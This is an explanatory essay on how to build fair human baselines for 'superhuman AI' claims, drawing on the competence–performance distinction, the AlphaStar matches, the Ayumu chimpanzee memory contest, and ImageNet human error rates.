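# Designing fair human baselines for claims that AI exceeds human ability

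## What a human baseline measures

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people, under stated conditions, against which researchers compare an AI system's score. Developers report baselines to support claims that a system has reached or passed "human level" on a task, and such comparisons now appear in work on games, image recognition, exam questions, medicine, persuasion and software. The evidence is usually that a system scored higher than the average of a group of people who took the same test or a similar one. Researchers, or headline writers after them, then conclude that AI exceeds humans at the ability the test is named after.

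Concluding that an AI system exceeds human ability because it scores higher assumes that the human score accurately measures what people can do, which it may not. People who have never seen the task, misread the instructions, type slowly or run out of time will score below their ability, and a system can then outscore them without being any better at the task. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that "human-level" claims depend on the benchmark and on who supplied the human data, often graduate students, collaborators or crowd workers. The reviews it cites found small convenience samples, people and models tested on different items, and no statement of uncertainty. These problems don't make any particular claim false. Some AI leads are probably too large for a better baseline to close, but the two scores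 alone don't show which ones.

### Performance and competence

Psychologists have dealt with a version of this problem for decades, because they compare adults with infants and people with animals. They rely mainly on a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced into linguistics in 1965 between competence, an underlying capacity such as a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that comparisons of people with machines should respect the same distinction. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb. A listener who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses knows how English clauses work, but has too little working memory to hold them all at once. Working memory is a performance constraint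 here, meaning a factor that limits a score but isn't the capacity of interest. A monolingual English speaker who can't follow Mandarin, by contrast, lacks the knowledge itself.

A failure caused by missing knowledge looks the same as one caused by some other limitation, so researchers have to change the test to tell them apart. In one of Firestone's examples, babies drop their toys with no apparent concern for gravity. They might not know that unsupported objects fall, or they might only have poor control of their hands. Psychologists tested this without requiring infants to use their hands. They showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating one, as if surprised. This suggests that the infants already knew unsupported objects fall.

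Chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak English, and their vocal tract is an obvious constraint. To get around it, researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and children and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the syntax. Firestone takes this as much better evidence that chimpanzees lack a linguistic competence than their failure to speak. A fairer human baseline for AI can likewise confirm a difference as easily as remove it, so asking for one doesn't amount to trying to put humans back ahead.

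Good performance can mislead as well. Melanie Mitchell retells the story of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a write-up of a 2025 keynote lecture. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was reading the questioner's face, and failed whenever the questioner didn't know the answer or stood where Hans couldn't see his face. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) contrast a student who passes by cheating with a competent student who fails because of anxiety. They define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids the question of whether a machine "knows" anything.

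### An accounting of the gap

Some simple bookkeeping makes the problem easier to see. Treat each score as an ability minus whatever the test conditions cost:

human score = human ability − human loss

AI score = AI ability − AI loss

Subtracting the human line from the AI line gives

observed gap = difference in ability + (human loss − AI loss)

In an example with invented numbers, people new to a test average 60 out of 100, people who have practised average 80, and the AI scores 75. A researcher who tests only newcomers reports that the AI leads by 15 points. Suppose that 80 is the true human ability and that the AI lost nothing to the test conditions. Then the AI's ability is 5 points below the human level, but the newcomers lost 20 points to the conditions, so the measured lead is −5 + (20 − 0) = 15.

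Now suppose that a clumsy prompt lowered the AI's score by 10 points, so that its ability is really 85. The sum becomes 5 + (20 − 10), which is 15 again. The published scores are the same in both cases, but the AI is worse than people in the first and better in the second. The AI is better only if its test conditions lowered its score by more than 5 points, which can't be determined from the scores of 60 and 75. Finding out requires changing a condition and testing again. Even the practised score of 80 is only a lower bound on human ability, since better pay or more time might have raised it to 85.

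The equation also shows that human loss can overturn a claim that AI exceeds humans, while an ordinary AI loss only means that the claim is too modest. A tester with a limited budget should therefore spend much of it on the human participants. An AI loss below zero can also overturn the claim, because it means the system scored above its ability. Mitchell lists several ways this can happen, beginning with benchmark questions that were already in the system's training data.

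A species-fair comparison is one in which differing performance constraints don't decide the result. It doesn't require perfect conditions for either humans or AI, because conditions that lower both scores equally don't change the gap between them.

Adding up points in this way fails near the top of a scale, where people who score 97 can't gain 20 points from practice. A more serious problem is that practice can do more than remove confusion about the task. An hour of it mostly does that, but six months may build a skill the person didn't have before. Whether those later gains count as recovered loss or new ability depends on what the tester means by the ability.

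### Three ways to make a comparison fair

Firestone draws three methods from experiments on image recognition. Two of them even out the constraints by adding one to the less burdened side.

One method is to impose human limits on the machine. Image-classifying networks are prone to adversarial examples, pictures altered so slightly that a person still sees a cat but the network labels it a dog. A network receives every pixel of the file, whereas a person sees the picture on a screen, through an eye that blurs it further. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues built attacks that had to work on networks whose input first passed through a model of the human retina. The alterations that still worked looked doglike to people too, and people who saw the altered cat only briefly tended to call it a dog. Different input therefore explains part of the gap that some researchers had taken as proof that people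 and networks process images in radically different ways. Firestone doesn't suppose that it explains every adversarial example.

Experimenters can also do the reverse and give humans the limits that machines have. Networks of that period could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When experimenters made people choose from such lists, their answers became more like the machines' odd-looking ones.

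Sometimes a fair comparison requires a different version of the task for each side. Psychologists who study how different species learn from reward give rats water, children stickers and adults money. Paying all three in dollars would be equal treatment, but it would not show how rats learn. Firestone's machine example uses small crops of photographs. People recognise the object in a crop until it shrinks past a critical size, and then their accuracy collapses. Networks shown the same crops declined gradually, and the experimenters inferred that human recognition rests on discrete features in a way that machine recognition does not. But they had chosen the crops by testing people. When Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, adapted the experiment so that the network's own responses determined its crops, the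 network's accuracy also dropped sharply.

Firestone also describes a case like Nim's for machines. Nine networks from the late 2010s learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one same-or-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. The shapes were plain, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and handicapping the people would have been irrelevant, so the gap reflected a real difference between people and those particular networks.

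### When the machine wins

Firestone says he is writing about machine failures, but his reasoning also applies to machine successes if the roles are swapped. When a system outscores people, the people are in the infant's position, and the tester has to ask whether something other than the ability being tested lowered their scores. Firestone touches on this when he remarks that game-playing systems often have a constant view of the whole map, machine-speed calculation and superhuman response times.

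The clearest early case is StarCraft II, a fast strategy game in which players gather resources and command armies in real time. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reported that its system had beaten two professionals, TLO and MaNa, by five games to nil each. The system read the properties of all visible units across the map directly from the game, while human players see one screenful at a time and must keep moving the camera. DeepMind then built a version that also had to move a camera, and MaNa beat a prototype of it in an exhibition match.

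AlphaStar's loss to MaNa with a camera view doesn't establish that the map view explains its ten earlier wins. The camera prototype had trained for only seven days, so the match changed both the view and the amount of training, and the camera version was almost as strong as the original on DeepMind's internal ratings. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won through better decisions, not through its interface or faster clicking, and pointed out that it averaged 277 actions per minute against MaNa's 390. Five days after publication, DeepMind added that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* leans towards speed and accuracy as the explanation, but warns that raw action counts can't settle the question, because mouse precision, the camera and the difference between combat and non-combat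 actions all matter. A match that changed only one constraint would have been better evidence than these averages.

When a machine succeeds, researchers can also lift the constraints on humans instead of adding constraints to the machine. They can give people practice, pay, notes and more time. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) follows this idea to its limit. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had a database of opening moves for its 1997 match with Garry Kasparov, and its makers had prepared openings with him in mind. Kasparov complained that he had not been able to study the machine's earlier games. Giving him those games seems fair. Giving him the opening tables is debatable, and giving him a spare board to try out moves is more so. At the limit, he would have his own chess program and just relay its moves, and the match would no longer test a human. Elicitation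 has to stop short of that, and the stopping point belongs in the description of the baseline.

### The inflated human

*Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) describes anthropofabulation, the tendency to define a mental ability by its human form while exaggerating how well humans perform. This bias comes from introspection and cultural tradition, which make human abilities look better than they are. In animal research, it led sceptics to overlook plain mismatches in test conditions, such as children being tested on a caregiver's lap while chimpanzees faced a stranger behind Plexiglas.

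Buckner's machine example concerns the complaint that neural networks need far more training data than people do. In an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, he considers an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes. Common sense would count this as one example, but he suggests that tens of thousands might be fairer, because human vision takes in roughly 10 to 12 distinct images a second and the brain replays experience during sleep. The figure is rough, and Buckner admits that it is hard to say which features of perception belong in the comparison. Even so, he is right that critics examined the machine's side closely and gave very little scrutiny to how the human side was selected and scored.

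Anthropofabulation puts human ability at a level nobody has measured. If people score 60 without practice and 80 with it, a critic who imagines that they could manage 95 can explain away any AI score below that. The remedy is to require anyone who claims that a test condition lowered human scores to show that some group of people scored higher once the condition changed.

Millière and Rathkopf describe two related biases against language models. The first, auxiliary oversight, is the assumption that a model's failure always shows a missing competence. Other causes they list include extra demands made by the test's wording or format and limits on how much computation the model may use. One experimental model got a sentence about glow sticks and mason jars wrong after a few internal steps but right after more. The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a method unlike the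 human one can't be genuine competence. They argue that a model that looks up memorised sums is not competent at addition, but one that has learned a general procedure is, even if no person adds that way.

The opposite mistake is anthropomorphism, inferring human capacities too readily from what a machine does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) treats the distinction between competence and performance as a guard against both errors. It probably is one, but it is weaker than it looks, because two people can agree on every score and still disagree about competence if they mean different things by it. Buckner, for example, cites critics who hold that "real" learning requires being able to demonstrate what one has learned from formal definitions, a standard that children learning to walk would not meet.

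### Three claims, three baselines

"AI exceeds humans" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own human baseline.

The claim that AI exceeds human ability can mean that AI has the greater underlying capacity. In that case, both sides should be tested near their best. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, reports a useful definition by Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". For people, appropriate conditions would include practice, clear instructions, a reason to care and enough time. These conditions may differ from the machine's, and the test may differ too. With the invented numbers from earlier, the human baseline for this claim is at least 80, so an AI score of 75 doesn't support it.

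The claim that AI exceeds human ability can mean that AI gets better results under equal conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes baselines in which people receive the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the AI. It would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This kind of claim is the easiest of the three to check but the least informative about capacity, because identical conditions can affect people and AI very differently. The newcomers' 60 looks like the right baseline if the AI also took the test without preparation, but it is hard to say what that means for a trained model. Each AlphaStar agent, for example, had played up to 200 years of StarCraft before it faced a professional.

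The claim can also mean that AI gives better results in real use. The baseline is then whoever does the work now, with the reference books, software, colleagues and deadlines they normally have. The figure to beat is 80 if practised people do the job and 60 if the realistic alternative is a novice. Canaan and colleagues note that a "superhuman" system is impractical as a replacement if running it costs several times as much as hiring a person. The test also has to resemble the job, and Mitchell argues that benchmark scores rarely predict what a model can do in the world.

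An AI system can be more capable than a person without being more useful in practice, and the reverse is also possible. A system less capable than a trained specialist may still be the better choice overnight, when no specialist is available, and one that outperforms specialists under exam conditions may be useless in an office.

### Speed and other disputed advantages

Whether to remove a difference such as speed depends on whether it is part of the ability that the claim names. Canaan and colleagues point out that chess would be unfair if stronger weightlifters started with better pieces, because strength has nothing to do with chess. Nobody thinks weightlifting is unfair for favouring the strong, because strength is part of the ability being tested.

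Many cases are less clear than weightlifting. One rough guide is how people treat the same advantage among themselves. Esports organisers have disqualified players for using programmable mice, which is why critics objected when OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2 could issue precise commands that a person would have to assemble from key presses and mouse movements. This guide doesn't always work. Canaan and colleagues observe that people praise a human player for knowing more openings, calculating further ahead or staying calmer, but call the same advantages unfair in a machine.

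*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the AlphaStar team's later paper, argues that the game's makers designed it with human hands and reaction times in mind, and that removing those limits "changes the nature of the game". The team therefore capped the system's action rate and accepted delays. That is a good reason if the claim is about playing StarCraft. If the aim is to control an industrial process, the cap would throw away a real advantage. Canaan and colleagues make the same point about real-world problems that call for rapid action.

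They sort the possible sources of unfairness into seven: input, output, experience, knowledge, computing power, psychology and common sense. They conclude that equalising all seven would require a machine that was essentially a flesh-and-blood human. That seems right, and it means no contest can be fair in every respect. This is less of a problem for a claim that specifies the ability and the conditions, because only some of the seven will then matter; a claim about chess, for example, doesn't require the machine to move the pieces with a robot arm.

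The choice of baseline can determine whether AI appears more persuasive than humans. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI led specially coached debaters by 4.1 percentage points of attitude change, but by 0.0 when it had to write at human speed and length. Someone asking whether AI argues better, word for word, should control for speed and length by using the matched comparison. A campaign manager choosing between AI and people for an online chat has no reason to slow the AI down, so the 4.1-point lead is the relevant result.

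## A chimpanzee that beat students at remembering numbers

Unequal practice alone can decide a comparison, and it probably decided a well-known memory contest at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute. Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, reported that after seeing five numerals for a fifth of a second, a young chimpanzee named Ayumu recalled their positions more accurately than any of nine university students. They concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. Other experimenters then gave people practice at the same task, and those people matched or beat Ayumu.

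### The training and the test

Inoue and Matsuzawa worked with six chimpanzees, three mothers and their offspring. Ayumu's mother, Ai, already knew Arabic numerals and had learned to label sets of objects with the right number. The other five had taken part in many studies, but none with numerals. In 2004, when the offspring were four, the researchers began teaching all three pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in ascending order on a touch screen, with the positions changing on every trial. The chimpanzees could then also order sequences with gaps, such as 2-3-5-8-9.

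About a year later the researchers added a masking task. As soon as the chimpanzee touched the lowest numeral, white squares covered the others, and it had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals underneath. A chimpanzee touching squares at random would get five numerals right once in 120 tries. All six chimpanzees mastered the task. The young ones generally did better than their mothers, and Ayumu did best.

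In the masking task, the player can look for as long as it likes before the first touch. The contest with people used a new version, the limited-hold task, which removed that choice:

1. The player touches a white circle to start the trial.
2. Five numerals, drawn at random from 1 to 9, appear at scattered positions.
3. After 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, white squares cover all five.
4. The player touches the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals, and one wrong touch fails the trial.

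Inoue and Matsuzawa chose 210 milliseconds because a person takes about that long to make one eye movement, so nobody has time to look around the screen.

When the numbers appeared for 650 milliseconds, the students and Ayumu each got about 80% of trials right, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. At 210 milliseconds, the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed near 80%. Ai scored below the students' average and, like them, did worse as the display time got shorter.

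The students' scores at 650 milliseconds show that they understood the instructions and could work the screen, so their trouble at 210 milliseconds came from the short display. Either people can't take in five numerals that fast, or the students hadn't yet learned how.

### Same apparatus, different preparation

Inoue and Matsuzawa described the contest as an objective comparison "under exactly identical conditions". The screen, timing and scoring were the same for both species, but each chimpanzee had ten 50-trial sessions and each student had one.

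Those ten sessions probably matter less than the training that came before them, because Ayumu's scores held up at the short durations from his first session. The chimpanzees practiced in four sessions a day, five or six days a week, according to a post on the cognitive science blog cogsci.nl that cites the study's supplementary data. If those sessions also had 50 trials each, Ayumu was doing 1,000 to 1,200 trials a week, at least twenty times what each student did in total.

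The students had their own advantage, having used numerals since childhood, but it probably didn't help them much. Knowing that 5 comes after 3 doesn't teach anyone to take in a scattered display without moving their eyes, or to remember five positions while reaching for the first. *The Chimp Challenge*, in which Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the task online, suggests what beginners do wrong. The distance the eye would have to travel from numeral to numeral predicted players' scores better than the display time did. They inferred that people were trying to look at the numerals one by one, which 210 milliseconds is too short to allow.

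The contest could be fair only if the people were trained too, because a chimpanzee has to be taught the order of the numerals before it can be tested.

### What happened when people practised

In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) put the chimpanzee Ayumu's accuracy at about 79% when the numerals were shown for 210 milliseconds. They pointed out that he had practised for many sessions before he was measured, while the students had not practised at all. They then gave two people practice at the task, and both reached Ayumu's level.

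A year later Cook and Wilson (2010) trained two university students, who scored 93% and 97%. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2021) reports that the students followed the same training protocol as Ayumu. Merlijn van Veen, a Dutch reader of *Science News*, had meanwhile tried the test at home and reported scoring about 70%. This is only an anecdote, but the score is about what one would expect from a keen amateur.

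Ayumu led unpractised students by about 39 points at 210 milliseconds, but he was level with practised people or 14 to 18 points behind them. If the four practised people started near the students' average, practice appears to have raised their scores by at least as much as Ayumu's lead over the students.

The 2007 result suggested that human adults can't do what Ayumu did, and a single adult who does it is enough to refute that. But a sample of four is too small to show how well a typical person would do after the same training, because these four may have been unusually gifted or patient. Showing that practised humans are better than chimpanzees at this task would require testing many more people, and more chimpanzees.

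In NHPR's *The Ultimate Animal Experience?*, Matsuzawa calls Ayumu's feat "something a chimpanzee can do immediately" and wonders why researchers would practise to become as good as a chimpanzee. He may be right that they did so partly out of wounded pride. But by Matsuzawa's own account of the project, Ayumu had also practised for years, so if practice disqualifies the human scores, it disqualifies Ayumu's too.

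With five numerals, a young chimpanzee performed about as well as practised human adults on a task that used human symbols. That is still surprising, but the results don't support the claim that his memory was superior.

### Eight and nine numerals

Matsuzawa's stronger reply is that a test with five numerals was too easy to show how good Ayumu was. Matsuzawa (2021) writes in *Primate Memory* that people improved when his team let them repeat the memory test many times, but none matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals.

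This claim is about the masking task, in which players choose how long to look, so it doesn't apply directly to the limited-hold contest. Matsuzawa supports it with a video but doesn't say how many people practised or for how long. He says people can usually manage nine numerals if they study them for ten to twenty seconds, so Ayumu's advantage on that task is largely speed.

Roberts and Quillinan cite Matsuzawa's 2009 review for the chimpanzee's score of 80% on the limited-hold task, with eight numerals shown for 210 milliseconds. They used an online game to look for people who could compete with that score. About 170 players completed some 16,500 trials in a month.

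On five-numeral trials at 210 milliseconds or less, 66 players averaged within 5% of Ayumu's score. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because Roberts and Quillinan had selected players who got more than 75% of their five-numeral trials right, which almost guaranteed a high average. The game was also easier than the original because it always showed consecutive numerals starting from 1, so players could work out some of them by elimination.

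Even with that help, the players succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts (3%) with nine numerals at 210 milliseconds, and the best player managed 18%. They still found the first numeral about 80% of the time, which suggests that they could read the display but forgot the positions within a touch or two. One player got 60% with seven numerals, but in only five trials. Roberts and Quillinan concluded that people can do better than the 2007 paper suggested, but that Ayumu is still ahead.

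However, the people he outperformed had hardly practised; the median player completed 24 trials. In the researchers' statistical model, every thousand earlier trials was associated with about 11 percentage points more numerals correct, though part of that may be because better players kept playing. The comparison at eight and nine numerals therefore has the same flaw as the original one at five. Training people could produce a different result at eight than at five, though, because adults may be unable to learn to hold eight positions in memory. To find out, someone would have to train people for months on eight randomly drawn numerals. The experiments by Silberberg and Kearns and by Cook and Wilson don't settle this question because they were designed to address the five-numeral result.

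It's also uncertain whether the task measures working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and use it. Read and colleagues fairly object that Inoue and Matsuzawa varied how long the numerals were visible but never how long the player had to remember them. Matsuzawa's only answer is that Ayumu once finished a trial correctly after a noise distracted him for about ten seconds. Read and colleagues also write that Ayumu lost his ability when the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, which they take as a sign that he wasn't using working memory. But in the 2007 paper, his accuracy didn't change significantly with display time.

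### The best of six chimpanzees

Inoue and Matsuzawa chose Ayumu for the contest because he was the best of the three young chimpanzees, and Ai because she was the best of the mothers. The nine students were not selected this way. If chimpanzees and people had identical abilities and training, the top scorer among six chimpanzees and nine people would still be a chimpanzee 40% of the time.

Ayumu's lead over the unpractised students was far too large to be luck, but he was only one chimpanzee. If the researchers had tested only Ai, they would have reported that people beat chimpanzees. The paper's significance tests don't show whether Ayumu's result applies to other chimpanzees. The tests have 29 degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of independent observations left for estimating random variation) although only eleven individuals took part, so they appear to count sessions instead of individuals.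 Extra sessions with Ayumu measure his ability more precisely but give no information about other chimpanzees.

Matsuzawa's *Symbolic representation of number in chimpanzees* (2009) reports that all three young chimpanzees outperformed human adults at memorising briefly shown numerals. If so, Ayumu was less of an exception than the 2007 contest suggests. But the other two had the same kind of training, so practice may explain their scores too. The review also lists tasks on which chimpanzees did worse than people, including imitation.

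The ages were also mismatched, since Ayumu was young and the students were adults. Inoue and Matsuzawa compare his performance to eidetic imagery, a detailed visual memory that some children have and most lose as they grow up. Ai's poor scores fit the idea that chimpanzees lose it too. Discover magazine suggested comparing Ayumu with human children, who would have been a better match than Cook and Wilson's students or the original nine students.

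Selecting the best animals has distorted other comparisons. Read and colleagues examined a 2019 experiment by Völter and colleagues in which chimpanzees searched closed boxes for food and had to avoid reopening empty ones. In one version, the chimpanzees could use only the boxes' appearance to guide their search. Only one chimpanzee, Kofi, reached the hardest level, which had six boxes. He opened an average of 5.67 boxes before making a mistake. Völter and colleagues compared this with an average of 4.0 for seven-year-old children and described chimpanzees' abilities as remarkable.

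Read and colleagues estimated that the other eight chimpanzees would have averaged 3.36 with six boxes, about the level of a child just under four. They had excluded Kofi as an outlier, which biased the result against the chimpanzees. Including him raises the average to about 3.6, still below the seven-year-olds.

### Which apes, and which people

Unequal preparation favoured the ape in the Ayumu contest, but critics of ape research more often complain that it favours humans. In *BIZARRE chimpanzees do not represent "the chimpanzee"*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2010) objected to drawing conclusions about a whole species from animals raised in barren institutions, zoos and other unusual settings. The three psychologists later took up the argument of Stephen Jay Gould's *The Mismeasure of Man*, which criticised studies that ranked human groups by inborn intelligence. NPR (2017) explained in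 its report on their critique that groups with different environmental histories get different test results without any innate difference between them.

The primatologist Christophe Boesch makes a similar case against Daniel Povinelli's *Folk Physics for Apes*, a book about how chimpanzees understand the physical world. Povinelli tested seven young chimpanzees, five of them hand-reared orphans and two separated from their mothers after their first year. In *Mothers, Environment, and Ontogeny Affect Cognition*, Boesch (2020) points out that a wild chimpanzee suckles for about five years and stays constantly with its mother until about ten. He cites studies linking early separation to lasting changes in the brain, and studies in which wild capuchin monkeys chose the right tools immediately and outperformed captive ones. He thinks Povinelli's findings apply to the seven captive chimpanzees he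 tested and can't be generalised to chimpanzees as a whole.

Defenders of laboratory work, including Povinelli, Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, reply that field observers can see what animals do but need controlled experiments to find out how they do it. Boesch accepts this argument only when the captive animals have had the same life experience as wild ones. In *Methodological Challenges in the Study of Primate Cognition*, Tomasello and Call concede that captive groups aren't always comparable and that generalising to wild populations is never certain, but add that field studies are expensive to replicate and also have comparability problems. They propose that researchers deposit their data and videotapes in shared archives.

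Boesch is persuasive that seven orphans can't represent a species, but that doesn't mean captivity always lowers scores. Povinelli suggested that contact with humans might have given his chimpanzees a better grasp of physical objects than wild ones have, and Ayumu shows how an unusual upbringing can help on a test. His mother raised him in a multigenerational group with a large outdoor compound, so he wasn't deprived in the way Boesch describes. He also spent his infancy on her lap, watching her work at a computer.

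## Image recognition with a fixed list of a thousand labels

Practice also affected the human score in the best-known contest between people and image-recognition systems. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. An annual competition based on it gave entrants 1.2 million photographs to learn from and another 100,000 to classify. Each photograph had one official label from a list of a thousand. A system could name five labels per photograph and failed only if none matched the official one.

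In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported that a set of neural networks had an error rate of 4.94%, against a published human rate of 5.1%. He and colleagues believed their system was the first to beat people at this task. A Google team soon reported 4.82%. Neither figure shows that machines see better than people in general, as He and colleagues acknowledged about their own result. Their system missed 38% of the photographs labelled "spotlight", and they noted that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects.

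### One annotator's error rate

The 5.1% human error rate came from one person. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues built a web page that showed a photograph beside a list of all thousand categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator could scroll through or search the list, then picked five categories.

Untrained people found it extremely hard to choose among a thousand labels, so Russakovsky and colleagues relied on two annotators who had practised. The first practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on only 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. They averaged about a minute per photograph, though some dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes. On the 204 photographs that both labelled, the first made 11 errors and the second made 24, so the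 gap wasn't simply due to the second annotator getting harder pictures.

GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 competition, had an error rate of 6.8% on the first annotator's photographs and 5.8% on the second's, so it lost to the first annotator and beat the second. If the second annotator had been the baseline, machines would have passed "human level" in 2013, when the winning entry's error rate was 11.7%. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range* (2020) uses the same web page, by Andrej Karpathy, to estimate a beginner's performance, and counts three years from when machines reached an untrained person's level to when they reached a trained person's.

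Even against the first annotator, the 2015 lead was only the difference between error rates of 4.94% and 5.1%, or two or three photographs out of 1,500. A different random sample could easily have moved the human rate by half a percentage point. Russakovsky and colleagues also found about five wrong official labels in that sample.

Kaiming He and colleagues reached an error rate of 4.94% by combining six networks. Their best single network had an error rate of 5.71%, measured on a different set of photographs. Russakovsky and colleagues had also combined two people's answers, counting a photograph as correct if either annotator got it right. On the photographs both had labelled, this reduced the human error rate to 2.4%, against 4.9% for GoogLeNet. This method favours the people, because they had up to ten guesses between them, but comparing six networks with one person favours the networks.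 The fairest reading of the 2015 result is that networks had drawn level with one well-practised person under the competition's rules.

### A long list and one accepted answer

Those rules suited networks better than people. A network calculates a score for every category on the list, whereas people can forget that a category exists. About a quarter of the first annotator's errors (18 photographs) and nearly half of the second's came from not realising that the right category was available. Once someone pointed the category out, it was usually obvious that it applied.

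Knowing which labels are on the list is an auxiliary task demand, because it is separate from the ability to recognise a letter opener. If the first annotator had avoided the 18 errors that came from not knowing the list, the human error rate would have been about 3.9%, and neither of the 2015 systems would have beaten it.

Dog breeds make up 118 of the thousand categories, and 37% of the first annotator's errors involved telling apart similar animals or other closely related things, compared with 7% of GoogLeNet's. Someone who can't distinguish two breeds of terrier lacks the relevant knowledge, so this looks like a real machine advantage, at least over people who aren't dog experts. It is less clear how much this advantage should count towards a claim about "image recognition", because few people would devote more than a tenth of such a test to dogs.

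The competition also accepted only one label per photograph, even when several were true. In one example, a groom and people in gowns and suits stand in the foreground, but the official label is "picket fence". *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) asked annotators which labels were valid for each photograph. For more than 70% of photographs, they chose another label at least half as often as the official one. According to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), the official label often just reflected the search term used to find the photograph.

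Allowing five guesses makes up for some of this, but it also makes some questions too easy. The list includes five kinds of turtle, so anyone who sees a turtle can name all five and be sure of a point. Photographs with several objects caused errors for both GoogLeNet and people, but a network trained on 1.2 million examples can probably learn which object the label tends to name, which a person with 13 examples per category mostly can't do.

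### Five trained labellers

For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues spent a year building a better baseline. To fix the scoring, three of them reviewed every label that 72 models had proposed for some 40,000 photographs and marked it right or wrong, so a photograph could have several correct answers. People and models then got one guess per photograph instead of five.

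Five of the researchers served as the human labellers. They trained on photographs outside the test, with immediate feedback and special drills on dogs, monkeys and insects. They also wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge on difficult breeds. During the test they could use the guide and 100 example pictures per category, and they had no time limit. The median time was 26 seconds per photograph, but one photograph took 40 minutes.

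The test used 2,000 photographs, half from the original ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set that four of the study's six authors had collected by closely following the original procedure. The table shows the percentage of photographs that people and the best model of the time labelled correctly, both overall and for the 590 categories of inanimate objects.

| | Original, all | New, all | Original, objects | New, objects |
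|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 95.5 | 89.6 | 95.0 | 89.1 |
| Lowest labeller | 91.9 | 91.1 | 97.0 | 96.7 |
| Average of the five | 95.2 | 94.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Highest labeller | 97.3 | 96.7 | 99.1 | 99.8 |

On the original photographs, the best model was about as accurate as the average labeller. It was less accurate than all five labellers on photographs of objects. Its accuracy fell by about six points on the new photographs, while no labeller's changed by more than a point. All five labellers failed on the same ten photographs, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, whereas all 72 models failed on the same 27, of which 19 showed objects such as a cup or a nail.

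Shankar and colleagues found that their five labellers were 3 to 9 percentage points more accurate than the models of early 2015, when claims of superhuman accuracy first appeared. By this baseline, those claims were wrong. Models caught up around 2020, though people were still more accurate at labelling objects.

The study has weaknesses that favour the human labellers. Three of them had reviewed the test photographs while preparing the answer key, though they then stayed away from the photographs for six months. The other two had never seen them, and both still scored above the best model, one by only 0.2 points on the original set. The labellers also judged their own answers, but they mixed them with the models' answers and didn't look up which were theirs. Five motivated researchers with a 400-page guide are a reasonable baseline for a claim about what people can do, but a poor one for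 a claim about what an ordinary person would do if handed the list.

### Giving people the machine's list

The fixed list can also make machines look bad. A network trained on ImageNet can't answer "none of these", so it has to give even an image of coloured static one of its labels. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) used the second of Firestone's three methods and put people under the same restriction, to see whether they would agree with the machine's odd answers.

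"Humans can decipher adversarial images" used 48 odd-looking patterns that other researchers had generated to fool a network called AlexNet, which had labelled them as things like a bagel or a pinwheel. About 200 people recruited online saw each pattern with two labels, AlexNet's and one drawn at random from the other patterns, and guessed which one the machine had chosen. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and tended to prefer it for 45 of the 48 patterns.

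A random alternative makes this fairly easy, because colour alone makes an orange blob look more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore ran a version in which the alternative was AlexNet's own second choice, such as "pretzel" against "bagel". People still tended to prefer AlexNet's first choice, but for 71% of the patterns instead of 94%. In another version, people saw all 48 labels at once. AlexNet's label was among the five most popular human answers for 63% of the patterns, compared with about 10% by chance. Asking "What is this?" instead of asking people to think like a machine made little difference.

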